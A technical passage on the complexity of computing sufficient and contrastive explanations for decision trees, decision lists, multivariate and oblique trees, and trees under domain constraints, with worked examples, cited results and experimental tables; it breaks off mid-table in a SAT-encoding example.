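The next step limits these numbers. Suppose the instance belongs to the rarer class, and a reason fixes some but not all of the features in each of two groups, P and Q. If no further leaf becomes blocked, replacing one fixed feature from Q with an unfixed one from P doubles the chance of reaching leaves whose terms contain the features of P but not those of Q, halves it for leaves whose terms contain the features of Q but not those of P, and leaves the others unchanged. At least one of this swap and its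 reverse does not lower the score, and repeating it leaves one of the groups with all or none of its features fixed. The program therefore needs to consider only reasons in which at most one group is partly fixed, apart from up to m groups that each contribute a single feature to block a leaf.

If the instance belongs to the more common class, there are only m opposite leaves. A feature in the reason is superfluous if the other features already block every opposite leaf that it blocks, because dropping it makes no opposite leaf reachable and never makes one more likely. Each feature in a minimal reason must therefore be the only one that blocks some opposite leaf, so the reason has at most m features. With 100 features and m = 3, a program can try all 166,751 sets of up to three features.

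The running time that Ordyniak and colleagues state for both cases is proportional to

6^m · 3^(m²) · 4^(3^m) · m · n.

| m | Steps per feature | Steps for 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,152 | about 115,000 |
| 2 | 1.5 billion | 150 billion |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^25 |

The bound is already impractical at m = 3. It assumes that all 3^m groups occur and that the program tries every combination of them, so a careful implementation might do much better on real trees. Nobody seems to have tried this. The paper reports no implementation or experiments, and it leaves open whether a single-exponential running time is possible. For now, the result mainly shows that the difficulty depends on the number of leaves in the rarer class rather than the number of features.

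### Decision lists and decision sets

A decision set is a collection of terms that all give the same class, with a default class for inputs that satisfy none of them. A decision list is a sequence of rules, each with its own class, and the first rule that applies determines the output. Explaining these classifiers is harder than explaining trees, even though they look simpler. Even finding a minimal exact reason is intractable in general, because checking whether a set of features is sufficient can amount to checking whether a formula is always true.

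Here, m is the number of terms or rules. For exact reasons, Ordyniak and colleagues again build a circuit of small rankwidth, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in m. For probabilistic reasons, the counting is more complicated because one input can satisfy several terms. As a decision set, f has the terms x1 and (x2 AND x3), which cover four and two inputs. One input satisfies both, so class 1 contains 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 inputs. In general, the sum has a positive or negative entry for each combination of terms, and there can be 2^m combinations.

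Ordyniak and colleagues (2026) claim fixed-parameter tractability for both kinds of model. The two arguments above for trees also work for decision sets, but the proof for lists has a gap. The swap between groups can lower the score when some entries in the sum are negative, which happens when a list alternates between classes.

One example has three switch features and two groups of five features. If any switch is 0, the class is 1 only when all ten grouped features are 1. If every switch is 1, the class is 1 unless one of the groups is all 1s. A list of nine rules can express this. At the instance with all switches at 0 and all grouped features at 1, fixing four features from each group gives a score of exactly 1/4, and no other kind of set with eight or fewer features scores that high. The algorithm never considers this set because it leaves two groups partly fixed, so at δ = 1/4 it returns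 nine features instead of eight. The result for exact reasons in lists does not depend on this step.

### Short explanations as the parameter

When the parameter is the explanation size k, W[2]-hardness makes a fixed-parameter algorithm unlikely. For trees, the only guarantee is that of exhaustive search, whose running time has k in the exponent. Ordyniak and colleagues state these results for exact reasons and extend them to probabilistic reasons in their 2026 paper.

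For small k, exhaustive search is still reasonable. With 100 features, a tree of 1,000 nodes and a billion steps per second, trying all sets of three features takes a fraction of a second, all sets of five a little over a minute, and all sets of ten more than six months. For decision lists and sets, a small k does not help in general, because even checking whether the empty set is a sufficient reason can be intractable.

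## Trees whose tests combine several features

The trees in the earlier sections test one feature per node, and the deletion algorithm finds a minimal reason in any of them in polynomial time. In a multivariate decision tree, a node may test a condition on several features at once, which can make the tree much smaller. For example, one node is enough for the parity function of n features, which needs 2^n leaves in an ordinary tree.

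Carbonnel and colleagues give a more realistic example, a tree that decides whether to buy a car.

```
2 seats OR low safety: no
otherwise: price below "high" OR maintenance cost below "high": yes
           otherwise: no
```

Ordinary trees with three levels were about one percentage point less accurate on this dataset. The multivariate tree's decisions are also easy to explain. For example, it assigns the class "yes" to a car with four seats, high safety, a low price and high maintenance costs. The car's seats and safety rule out the first leaf, and its price rules out the last, so these three features are a minimal reason for the classification.

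### Checking a candidate reason

Checking is harder when the conditions on a path share features. The following tree gives the instance (0,0,0) class 1 at the first branch and has only one leaf of the opposite class.

```
x1 OR x2 is false: class 1
x1 OR x2 is true: NOT x1 OR x3 is false: class 1
                  NOT x1 OR x3 is true: NOT x2 OR x3 is false: class 1

NOT x2 OR x3 is true: class 0
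```

Suppose an explanation fixes only x3 = 0. Each of the three conditions on the path to class 0 can still be satisfied on its own. But the second now requires x1 = 0 and the third requires x2 = 0, which makes the first false. No completion reaches class 0, so {x3} is a sufficient reason. The walk that works for ordinary trees would follow both branches at every node, reach the class 0 leaf and wrongly reject {x3}.

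A correct check must consider all the conditions on a path together. This is a constraint satisfaction problem, the task of deciding whether some assignment of possible values to variables meets every condition in a list. For each leaf of the opposite class, the list contains the conditions on its path and the values that the explanation fixes. The explanation is sufficient exactly when none of these problems has a solution. In an ordinary tree, each condition concerns one feature, so a program can check the features separately.

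The deletion algorithm does not change. With n features and m opposite leaves, it solves at most n × m constraint problems. If each takes polynomial time, so does finding a minimal reason.

However, an opposite leaf can now have several difference sets. In the example, one leaf gives two contrastive explanations, because changing x1 and x3 leads to class 0 and so does changing x2 and x3. A path with k conditions of the form "x OR y", each on its own pair of features, gives 2^k contrastive explanations for an instance in which every feature is 0. A program may therefore be unable to list them all quickly.

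### Why the check can be hard

The hardness proof by Carbonnel and colleagues uses a chain-shaped tree like the one above. Such a tree can be built for any list of conditions C1, ..., Ce. It tests the conditions in order and assigns class 1 as soon as one is false, or class 0 if all are true.

Finding a minimal reason for any instance of class 1 also determines whether some input satisfies all the conditions. If no input does, every input has class 1, so the empty set is sufficient and the algorithm must return it. Otherwise, the empty set is not sufficient, and the algorithm must return a non-empty set. If each condition is an OR of three features or their negations, deciding whether all the conditions can hold together is 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem.

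The tree in the proof has only one leaf of class 0, so having few leaves of one class does not help here, although it makes even the smallest reason easy to find in an ordinary tree.

Short paths do help, because if no path has more than d tests and no test involves more than r Boolean features, each constraint problem has at most d × r variables. A program can try all 1,024 assignments for five tests of two features each, whatever conditions the tests impose, but twenty tests of three features each give about 10^18 assignments.

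### Four kinds of Boolean test

For deeper trees, whether explanations stay tractable depends on which tests are allowed. The set of allowed conditions must be closed under negation, because each node has one branch where its condition is true and one where it is false. Carbonnel and colleagues proved that, if P ≠ NP, the check takes polynomial time for a finite set of Boolean conditions closed under negation exactly when all the conditions share one of four closure properties.

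Each property involves an operation that combines inputs feature by feature. A condition is closed under the operation if combining inputs that satisfy the condition always gives another input that satisfies it.

- **Min** combines two inputs, and the result is 1 where both are 1.
- **Max** combines two inputs, and the result is 1 where at least one is 1.
- **Majority** combines three inputs, and the result is the value that at least two of them have.
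- **Minority** combines three inputs, and the result is 1 where one or all three of them are 1.

A condition and its negation are both closed under min if one can evaluate the condition by reading features in a fixed order and stopping at the first 0. Each feature has an outcome, true or false, that applies when it is the first 0, and a default outcome applies when there is no 0. For example, "if x1 and x2, then x3" is true if the first 0 is x1 or x2, false if it is x3, and true if there is no 0. The min of two inputs keeps all their 0s, so its first 0 is also the first 0 of one of the inputs, and it has the same outcome as that input.

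Carbonnel and colleagues call these conditions star-nested Horn formulas. They are Horn formulas in which the sets of negated variables fit inside one another, as in

x1 AND (NOT x2 OR x3) AND (NOT x2 OR NOT x4 OR x5).

Here the sets are the empty set, {x2} and {x2, x4}. By contrast, (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) is not closed under min, because (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1) satisfy it but their minimum, (0,0,0,0), does not.

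A program solves the resulting constraint problems by drawing forced conclusions until it finds a contradiction or has nothing left to conclude. In one tree from the paper, the path to an opposite leaf has these four conditions:

- NOT x1 OR NOT x2 OR NOT x3 OR x6
- NOT x1 OR NOT x4 OR x5
- NOT x5 OR NOT x6
- NOT x2 OR x4

If the explanation fixes x1, x2 and x6 at 1, the third condition forces x5 = 0 and the fourth forces x4 = 1. The second condition then requires x5 = 1, which contradicts x5 = 0, so no completion reaches the leaf.

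**Max.** These conditions mirror the min case, with the first 1 deciding the outcome instead of the first 0. They are called star-nested anti-Horn formulas, such as x1 OR x2 OR x3. ORs of three features are closed under max, as are their negations, and ANDs of three features are closed under min, as are theirs, so a designer can allow either kind alone. Allowing both makes the check NP-hard, because a path could then require at least one of some three features to be 1 and at least one of another three to be 0, and 3-SAT is still NP-hard when every clause has one of these two forms.

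**Majority.** A condition closed under majority is an AND of clauses with at most two parts, each part being a feature or its negation. If three inputs satisfy such a clause, at least two of them make the same part true, and so does their majority. The negation must have this form too, which leaves only the square 2-CNF formulas:

- (a OR b) AND (c OR d)
- (a OR b) AND (b OR c) AND (c OR d)
- (a OR b) AND (b OR c) AND (c OR d) AND (d OR a)

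The letters stand for features or their negations and need not be different. If they label the corners of a square, the clauses correspond to two opposite sides, three sides or all four. The last formula is equivalent to (a AND c) OR (b AND d), the form that failed for min.

Every test on two Boolean features is a square 2-CNF formula, and so is "at least two of x1, x2 and x3". The test x1 OR x2 OR x3 is not, because (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) satisfy it but their coordinate-wise majority, (0,0,0), does not. "At least k of these four features" is not a square 2-CNF formula for any k from 1 to 4.

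**Minority.** The last group consists of linear equations modulo 2, such as "an odd number of x1, x2 and x3 are 1". Gaussian elimination solves systems of these equations by eliminating one variable at a time. A single test cannot combine two independent equations, because only a quarter of all inputs satisfy both. The other three quarters would also have to be the solutions of such a system, but no system has that many solutions unless every input is a solution.

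The theorem builds on Thomas Schaefer's 1978 proof that six kinds of Boolean constraint problem are solvable in polynomial time and all others are NP-complete. In one of the remaining two kinds, the all-0 input satisfies every condition, and in the other, the all-1 input does. Neither can occur in a tree with real tests, because an input that satisfies a condition violates its negation. Fixing a feature's value is compatible with all four closure properties, so fixing the values in the explanation never makes the problem harder.

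The same boundary applies to two other kinds of explanation. A minimal contrastive explanation is easy to find in the same cases, because the same check shows whether changing a set of features can change the class. *Tractable Explaining of Multivariate Decision Trees* (Carbonnel, Cooper and Marques-Silva, 2023) also considers explanations made of conditions from the instance's path, such as "at least two of these three", instead of individual feature values. These are tractable for the same four groups of tests.

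The result does not extend to smallest reasons, which are already hard to find in ordinary trees. Probabilistic reasons become harder to compute, because scoring a set of features may now require counting the inputs that satisfy an AND of two-variable clauses, which is #P-hard. Of the four groups, only linear equations keep counting easy in general, because Gaussian elimination also gives the number of solutions.

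### Features with three or more values

Features such as a safety rating or an age group have several ordered values, and tests compare them with a threshold, as in "safety at least medium". Carbonnel and colleagues show that the groups for min, max and majority still work if such comparisons replace Boolean features, with the median used instead of the majority. The tree may also contain any test on a single feature, even one that picks out an irregular set of values.

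Parity tests on three or more features become hard as soon as features have three values. We can see why by treating a feature x with values 0, 1 and 2 as two Boolean features, "x at least 1" and "x at least 2". Since the second implies the first, the only possible combinations are (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). This set is closed under min, max and majority, but not under minority, because the minority of its three members is the impossible combination (0,1).

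The proof of hardness uses graph colouring: give each vertex one of d colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. This is NP-hard for d of at least 3. Each vertex becomes a feature whose value is its colour. Suppose a path contains these two tests, where a bracket counts as 1 if the comparison in it is true:

[x1 ≥ a] + [x2 ≥ b] + [y ≥ 1] is even

[x1 ≥ a+1] + [x2 ≥ b+1] + [y ≥ 1] is even

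From the first line to the second, the first bracket changes exactly when x1 = a, and the second bracket changes exactly when x2 = b. Both sums are even, so either both brackets change or neither does. Therefore x1 = a exactly when x2 = b.

More tests of this kind can link x1 and x2 to an auxiliary feature z, so that x1 = a exactly when z = a, and x2 = a exactly when z = a′, for a fixed a′ ≠ a. Since z cannot equal both a and a′, x1 and x2 cannot both equal a. Repeating this for every value a, with a new auxiliary feature each time, ensures that x1 and x2 differ, as colouring requires for the two ends of an edge.

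When features have three or more values, even tests on two features can make the problem hard. A chain of equality tests between pairs of features directly expresses graph colouring. A lender's tree that repeatedly tests whether two regions are the same, such as those of an applicant's home, employer and bank, therefore belongs to a hard class. Testing which of two features is larger keeps the problem tractable, because the median preserves both "x1 ≥ x2" and its negation. So does testing whether one feature lies in a given range or another lies in a second range.

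Another way to shrink a tree is to keep one feature per node but make the test more flexible. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) proposes nodes that can, for example, send middle values one way and both extremes the other. On the paper's toy dataset, a tree with these nodes needs two of them, while a tree with ordinary thresholds needs six. Minimal reasons remain easy to find because each test still uses a single feature. This is not guaranteed for the paper's variant with flexible functions of two features, because such a function could test whether the two are equal.

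### Oblique trees

An oblique tree tests linear inequalities, such as "0.3 × income − 0.5 × debt is at least 10". If all the features are real numbers, the conditions on a path and the values fixed by an explanation form a system of linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether this system has a solution, however many features each inequality involves, so computing a minimal reason is tractable.

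*Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) uses the same leaf-by-leaf approach for a related task, finding the nearest input that the tree assigns to a chosen class. The program solves one optimisation problem for each leaf of that class and returns the best solution. It can also hold some features fixed, and any solution then shows that those features are not a sufficient reason. For a 25-year-old machine operator whom a tree classifies as earning under $50,000 a year, the program found an input of the other class that differs only in type of employer, occupation, capital gain and capital loss. The remaining eight features, including education, age and hours worked, are therefore not sufficient for the decision.

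The guarantee no longer holds if some features are integers or categories. For example, when features can only be 0 or 1, the clause x1 OR x2 OR NOT x3 is equivalent to the inequality x1 + x2 + (1 − x3) ≥ 1, so a chain-shaped oblique tree can express any 3-SAT problem. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada represent a feature with C categories by C variables, exactly one of which is 1. This gives a mixed-integer problem, which is NP-hard in general.

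One shortcut is to let these variables take fractional values and round the result. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada found that the rounded input could be far from the best one and sometimes did not get the target class at all. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient doesn't require rounding. If the system has no fractional solution, it has no 0/1 solution either, so the check never accepts an insufficient set. But it may reject a sufficient one, because a system with no 0/1 solution can still have a fractional one. For example, the four clauses on x1 and x2 that together exclude every 0/1 assignment all hold, as inequalities, when both variables are ½. Deletion with this check therefore returns a sufficient reason that may contain superfluous features.

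An exact solver is often fast enough that the shortcut is unnecessary. On six datasets, its average time for an oblique tree ranged from 2 to 810 milliseconds per instance. The income dataset, whose categories become almost 100 variables, was the slowest. Its trees in the example above have twelve features, so a deletion run at that speed would take about ten seconds.

A tree may be hard to read even when an explanation can be computed. Upadhya and Cohen consider oblique trees difficult to interpret on most datasets because each test involves so many features. Recent learning programs limit each test to two features so that a user can plot its boundary.

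### Comparison with ordinary trees

Carbonnel and colleagues tested whether multivariate trees are worth using on 47 datasets based on the public UCI repository. They allowed each test to be any combination of two threshold comparisons, which keeps minimal reasons tractable. To train the trees, they added every such combination as a new feature and ran Blossom, a program that searches for the most accurate tree of a given depth. The largest datasets had over four million possible tests. The time limit was ten minutes per tree, which was rarely enough to prove that a multivariate tree was optimal.

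The experiments compared multivariate trees of depth 5 with ordinary trees of depth 7. These depths were chosen so that explanations would have about the same length. A true OR can be explained by one feature, while a false OR or an exclusive OR needs two. If the possible kinds of test are equally common and all values are equally likely, a two-feature test contributes 1.4 features on average, so five tests contribute seven. The comparison was repeated on ten random splits of each dataset into training and test data.

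| Average over 47 datasets | Multivariate, depth 5 | Ordinary, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data | 0.861 | 0.852 |
| Tree size | 17.3 | 52.4 |
| Explanation length | 3.17 | 3.29 |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant on any single dataset, but the multivariate trees were more accurate on 34 of the 47. This suggests a small real advantage, although several of the datasets are variants of one another. The difference in size is clearer, as the multivariate trees have about a third as many tests. Since most of these tests combine two features, a multivariate tree still contains about 35 conditions on single features, compared with 52 in the ordinary tree.

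The explanation lengths are weaker evidence. Carbonnel and colleagues counted the features needed to explain the instance's path, without removing superfluous ones, so the figures do not show how long minimal reasons would be. Some of the averages also do not fit this description. One is 8.09 for ordinary trees of depth 7, whose paths can test at most seven features. Another is 0.07, although every path in a tree with any tests involves at least one feature. The experiment supports the claim that multivariate trees are more compact at similar accuracy, but it does not show which kind of tree gives shorter minimal reasons.

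### A checklist for choosing tests

A designer can keep minimal reasons tractable in trees of any depth by taking all the tests that combine several features from a single row of this table.

| Features | Tests to allow | Tests to exclude | How to check a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | any test on two features; "at least two of three" | ORs and ANDs of three or more | 2-SAT algorithm |
| Boolean | ANDs of any length; "if x1 and x2, then x3" | ORs of unnegated features | forced conclusions |
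| Boolean | ORs of any length | ANDs of unnegated features | forced conclusions |
| Boolean | "an odd number of these are 1" | ANDs and ORs | Gaussian elimination |
| Ordered, finitely many values | any combination of two thresholds; "x1 ≥ x2" | equality of two features; parity of three or more | consistency algorithm for constraints |
| Integer | x1 + x2 ≤ c or x1 − x2 ≤ c, for a constant c | other coefficients, such as 2 or 3 | special algorithm for two-variable inequalities |
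| Real | linear inequalities of any length | any linear test that also uses integers or categories | linear programming |

Three further points help in applying it:

1. Tests that compare one feature with a threshold fit into every row. Recoding a feature can also help. If "tenant" replaces "homeowner" throughout, a test that was in the wrong row may move to the right one.
2. For a Boolean test that is not in the table, list the inputs that satisfy it and try the four operations on them, then do the same for its negation. A test on three features has only eight inputs, so this takes at most a few hundred combinations.
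3. If a trained tree already mixes rows, look at its depth before retraining it. On short paths a program can try every assignment, and on longer ones a SAT or mixed-integer solver may still be fast.

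## When some combinations of feature values are impossible

Most decision trees use numerical or categorical features, such as age or blood type. The methods in the earlier sections treat each test in the tree as a separate Boolean feature, although these Boolean features depend on one another. For example, nobody can pass the test "age ≥ 30" and fail the test "age ≥ 18". Ignoring these dependencies makes exact reasons longer than necessary and distorts the probabilities used to define δ-sufficient reasons.

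### A tree with two age thresholds

Suppose a lender uses this tree.

```
age at least 18 = 0: refuse
age at least 18 = 1: age at least 30 = 1: approve
                     age at least 30 = 0: guarantor = 0: refuse

guarantor = 1: approve
```

The tree approves a 35-year-old without a guarantor. The difference sets of the two opposite leaves are {at least 18} and {at least 30}. A method that treats the tests as independent therefore returns "aged at least 18 and at least 30", in which "at least 18" is redundant.

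The probabilities are also wrong. Two of the eight combinations of Boolean values describe someone who is at least 30 and under 18.

| Fixed | Approved, of all completions | Approved, of possible completions |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
| no guarantor | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| at least 18 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| at least 30 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

At δ = 3/4, a program that counts all completions, including impossible ones, returns "at least 18" and rejects "at least 30", although only "at least 30" guarantees approval.

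### Sufficiency under constraints

Domain constraints are known relations between features that rule out some combinations of values. In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) define a set of an instance's feature values as a sufficient reason if every completion that satisfies the constraints has the same class as the instance.

Existing methods can compute these reasons if the classifier f is replaced with (NOT C) OR f, where C is the constraint formula and f is true for inputs in the class being explained. Impossible inputs then count as members of that class, so the explanation need not exclude them. With C AND f, the explanation would have to exclude every impossible input.

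Gorji and Rubin prove that every minimal reason computed without constraints contains a minimal reason computed with them. Constraints therefore never make the shortest reason longer. If a program ignores the constraints, an exact reason it computes is still correct but may be longer than necessary. This matters for tools such as the one in Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, whose programs for single trees turn each threshold into a separate Boolean variable and contain no rules linking these variables.

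Contrastive explanations can be wrong without constraints. *Theories*, a documentation page for the Python explanation library PyXAI, describes a model that grants a loan to anyone who earns at least $30,000, or who earns at least $20,000 and has repaid a previous loan. Alice earns $18,000 and has not repaid a loan. Without constraints, the library's smallest contrastive explanation changes only the test "at least $30,000", which is impossible because Alice would have to earn over $30,000 and still earn under $20,000. Once the user declares income as numeric, the library gives two possible ways to get the loan: earning at least $30,000, or earning at least $20,000 and repaying a loan.

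### How the check changes

For each leaf that predicts the opposite class, a program checks whether the fixed values, the conditions on the path to that leaf, and the constraints can all hold together. This is the check used for multivariate trees, with the constraints added.

Suppose the explanation in the lender's tree fixes only "at least 30". One opposite leaf requires an age under 18, which the constraint excludes. The other requires an age under 30, which contradicts the fixed value. That value alone is therefore sufficient. The deletion algorithm does not change.

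The difficulty of this check depends on the constraints. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding a minimal reason is NP-hard for arbitrary CNF constraints, even if the tree has only one test.

The argument is like the one for multivariate trees, but the hard formula is now in the constraint. The constraint is an arbitrary CNF formula with a new variable x added to each clause. The tree tests only x and gives class 1 exactly when x = 1, and the instance has x = 1. The constraint permits an input with x = 0 exactly when the original formula is satisfiable, so the empty set is sufficient exactly when that formula is unsatisfiable.

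The same paper proved that a program can find a minimal reason in polynomial time if it can quickly decide whether a given clause follows from the constraints. This condition holds for several common kinds of constraint.

| Constraints | Example | How to check a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold implications | "at least 30" implies "at least 18" | compare ranges |
| Two-literal clauses | no patient takes both drug A and drug B | 2-SAT algorithm |
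| Horn clauses | a rectangle that is also a diamond is a square | forced conclusions |
| One value per category | exactly one blood type | check each category separately |

Horn clauses are closed under min and two-literal clauses under majority, two of the closure properties from the previous section. A threshold implication is both a Horn clause and a two-literal clause, so adding threshold implications to either kind keeps the problem tractable. Other mixtures can be hard. For example, "each vertex has exactly one of three colours" and "these two vertices are not both red" are easy separately, but constraints of these two types can together express graph colouring.

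Finding the smallest reason remains NP-hard even when the constraints are tractable. Finding the smallest contrastive explanation remains easy under two-literal clauses but becomes NP-hard under Horn clauses, again even for a tree with one test.

For δ below 1, a program must count permitted completions, and two-literal clauses make this as hard when they are constraints as when they are tests. Thresholds don't cause this problem if the original features are independent. Each leaf restricts each original feature to a range, so the probability of reaching the leaf is the product of the probabilities that each feature falls in its range. The probability for age can use the real age distribution of applicants, which is better than giving equal weight to the three age bands in the lender's tree.

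### Superfluous reasons

Constraints shorten some reasons but can also create new ones. Gorji and Rubin trained a tree to recognise wins for X in tic-tac-toe and explained its decision on one board where X had won. The decision had 8 minimal reasons without constraints, 11 once no square could hold both marks, and 46 once the board had to result from alternating moves. One of the new reasons was that three particular squares were empty and a fourth held an O. This reason guarantees the tree's decision, but few people would accept it as an explanation of why X won.

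Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show how many misleading reasons a constraint can create. Their classifier reads a single feature, and a constraint makes this feature 1 exactly when enough of the other features are 1. Suppose there are 21 features and "enough" means at least ten. The instance with every feature at 1 then has one sensible reason, the feature that the classifier reads, and 184,756 others, each consisting of ten features that it never reads. An auditor therefore cannot infer from a feature's appearance in a reason that the classifier uses it.

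Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping a reason only if no other reason covers all the permitted inputs it covers and more. In their example, this leaves only the sensible reason. However, testing whether a reason meets this condition is Π₂ᵖ-complete, so researchers believe it is harder than any problem in NP.

A simpler remedy takes less computation, but it only works if the constraints link tests on the same original feature and no others. The deletion algorithm then returns a reason that passes Cooper and Amgoud's test, as long as it tries to remove the strictest facts about each feature first. For someone aged 35, it should try to remove "at least 30" before "at least 18". If the weaker fact is enough, the algorithm can then remove the stricter one. In the opposite order, it removes "at least 18" because "at least 30" implies it, and may then have to keep "at least 30" even when "at least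 18" would have been enough.

### What "smallest" means for features with many values

The length of an explanation depends on what one counts. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) describes a patient aged over 55 with blood type A, whom a classifier labels as susceptible to a disease. If a reason can use only single values of a category, it is "aged at least 55, blood type A". If it can use sets of values, it is "aged at least 55, blood type A or B", which covers more people and shows that type B would give the same result.

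If each blood type has its own Boolean feature, "A or B" takes two facts to express, "not AB" and "not O", while "A" takes one. A program that minimises the number of Boolean facts therefore picks "A", the narrower explanation.

Gorji and Rubin found the same conflict in a tree trained on 6,945 patients with head injuries. One patient's path had five tests. Without constraints, the minimal reason had four facts: not in age group 6, not in age group 7, and one fact each about motor response and pupils. With constraints, "age group 1" could replace the two negative facts, giving a reason with three facts. The shorter reason applies to one age group and the longer one to five. Both use the same three original features, so they would be equally long if length were measured in features, and one could choose the more general reason without accepting a longer one.

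There are thus three different tasks that people might call finding the smallest reason:

- **Fix exact original values.** This finds the fewest original features but hides how far each value could change. In the paper by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, an applicant who earns $45,000 learns only that this exact income was enough.
- **Fix Boolean tests.** For the same applicant, this gives "at least $40,000" and also "at least $30,000 and a previous loan repaid". The first method misses the second reason because the exact income is sufficient alone. A range with two ends counts as two tests.
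- **Fix ranges or sets of values.** This needs as few original features as the first method, because whenever a range is sufficient, so is the exact value inside it. It also covers more inputs.

The number of Boolean tests can differ noticeably from the number of features. In a random forest for credit applications in PyXAI's documentation, 14 original features become 1,378 Boolean tests. One explanation contains 16 tests on only 13 features.

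For a single tree, handling the original features directly is usually simpler. The range-based difference sets described earlier for numeric features already respect the thresholds, provided that the program removes contradictory paths, so only constraints between different features remain. A Boolean encoding needs extra clauses, including 91 to prevent a categorical feature with 14 values from taking two at once, although solvers for multi-valued variables, such as Zhang, Zhou and Darwiche's *Dsat* (2026), avoid this.

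### Constraints learned from data

Threshold implications are true by definition. Other constraints may come from an expert, or from a program that searches the training data for rules without exceptions. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) describes such a program, which finds short rules such as "if the relationship is husband, then the marital status is married". With at most five conditions per rule, it found an average of 1,964 rules per dataset. It finished within 30 seconds on 59 of 62 prepared datasets.

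The experiments applied the rules to decision lists, boosted trees and neural networks with two-valued weights, but not to single decision trees. The table gives the average length of the smallest reason before and after adding the rules.

| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| Reoffending (compas) | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
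| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Reoffending (recidivism) | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

The rules had little effect on the average time per sufficient reason, which fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds for neural networks and rose from 80 to 82 milliseconds for boosted trees. Contrastive explanations became longer, as expected when the rules forbid some changes. For boosted trees, the smallest ones on the income data grew from 1.10 to 2.13 features on average, and the time per contrastive explanation across all datasets rose from 97 to 151 milliseconds.

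In *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of explanation for decision trees and random forests on 13 datasets. The first used only the threshold and category constraints, and the second also used up to 100,000 learned rules. The largest reduction in length was more than 96 per cent. To keep the running time polynomial, their program draws only conclusions that a single clause forces once the other variables in it have values. For example, it does not conclude b from (a OR b) and (NOT a OR b). Its explanations are still sufficient under the rules, but some may contain superfluous features.

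### When a learned rule is false

A rule that holds throughout the data may still have exceptions in the world, and an explanation that relies on it is then no longer guaranteed to hold. In an example from Audemard and colleagues, a forest approves a loan for a 33-year-old who earns $52,000, and a minimal reason is "aged 26 to 60, with an income over $50,000". Adding the rule that everyone aged 26 to 60 earns over $50,000 shortens this to "aged 26 to 60", which they present as a benefit. But the same forest refuses a 40-year-old who earns $20,000, so the shorter explanation is false for this person and omits income, the feature that changed the decision.

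Cooper and Amgoud examine the extreme case, in which a program treats the inputs in a dataset as the only possible ones. It can then find a minimal reason in polynomial time for any classifier, but the reasons for different decisions may contradict each other. For example, the reason a mouse is classified as a mammal might be that it feeds its young milk, and the reason an eagle is not might be that it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two reasons cannot both be right.

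Yu and colleagues tested their rules on data that the program had not used to find them, and found an average accuracy of about 99 per cent. An explanation that depends on ten rules, each about 99 per cent accurate, could still fail for up to 10 per cent of people. Audemard and colleagues discarded every test instance that broke a rule, so their experiments provide no evidence about exceptions.

A better reply is to show the user which rules an explanation depends on. Yu and colleagues' program removes the rules one at a time and restores any rule without which the explanation would no longer be sufficient. A loan officer who sees the rule "everyone aged 26 to 60 earns over $50,000" can reject it and recompute the explanation. The guarantee is then explicitly conditional on the listed rules, but the reader has to check those rules too, so the explanation is longer than its number of features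 suggests.

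## Using a SAT solver to find the smallest reason in one tree

Many trained trees have none of the structures that make the smallest reason easy to find. Different branches test the same features, the tree is not monotone, and both classes have many leaves. A SAT solver can often find the smallest exact reason in such a tree within seconds. For δ below 1, solvers are much slower, and simpler methods that don't guarantee the smallest set usually find one that is nearly as small.

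### Writing the problem as a formula

Arenas and colleagues ask the solver whether some sufficient reason has at most k features. Their formula has a variable p_i for each feature, which is true if the reason keeps feature i, and a variable r_u for each node, which is true if some completion reaches node u. It imposes four groups of conditions:

1. The root is reachable.
2. No opposite leaf is reachable.
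3. If a node is reachable, so is its child on the instance's branch. Its other child is reachable if the reason leaves the node's feature open, and unreachable if the reason keeps it.
4. At most k of the variables p_i are true.

Conditions 1 to 3 describe the walk that checks a sufficient reason. They amount to the Horn formula that Izza and colleagues use to find minimal reasons, and a program could solve them in linear time. Condition 4 makes the problem hard because it requires at least n − k of the n features to be open, which Horn clauses cannot express in general.

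Arenas and colleagues limit the reason to at most k features with a sequential counter, a standard construction with extra variables s_(i,j) that are true if the reason keeps at least j of the first i features. A few clauses for each of these variables update the count from one feature to the next, and others forbid keeping another feature once the count has reached k. This avoids using a separate clause to forbid each set of k+1 features, which would take more than 10^24 clauses for 784 features and k = 10.

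The whole formula has O(nk + |T|) variables and clauses, where |T| is the number of nodes. The counter usually accounts for most of them. With n = 784 features, k = 44 and a tree with 500 leaves, the counter requires about 70,000 clauses and the tree at most 2,000.

### A complete example

Take f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) and the instance (1,1,1) again, with labels for the nodes and leaves.

```
node 1: x1 = 1: leaf A, class 1
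        x1 = 0: node 2: x2 = 0: leaf C, class 0
                        x2 = 1: node 3: x3 = 0: leaf D, class 0

x3 = 1: leaf B, class 1
```

For k = 1, the counter needs only two variables, s1 and s2. s1 must be true if the reason keeps x1, and s2 must be true if it keeps x1 or x2. The formula then has 12 variables and 17 clauses.

| Condition | Clauses |
|---|---|
| The root is reachable | r1 |
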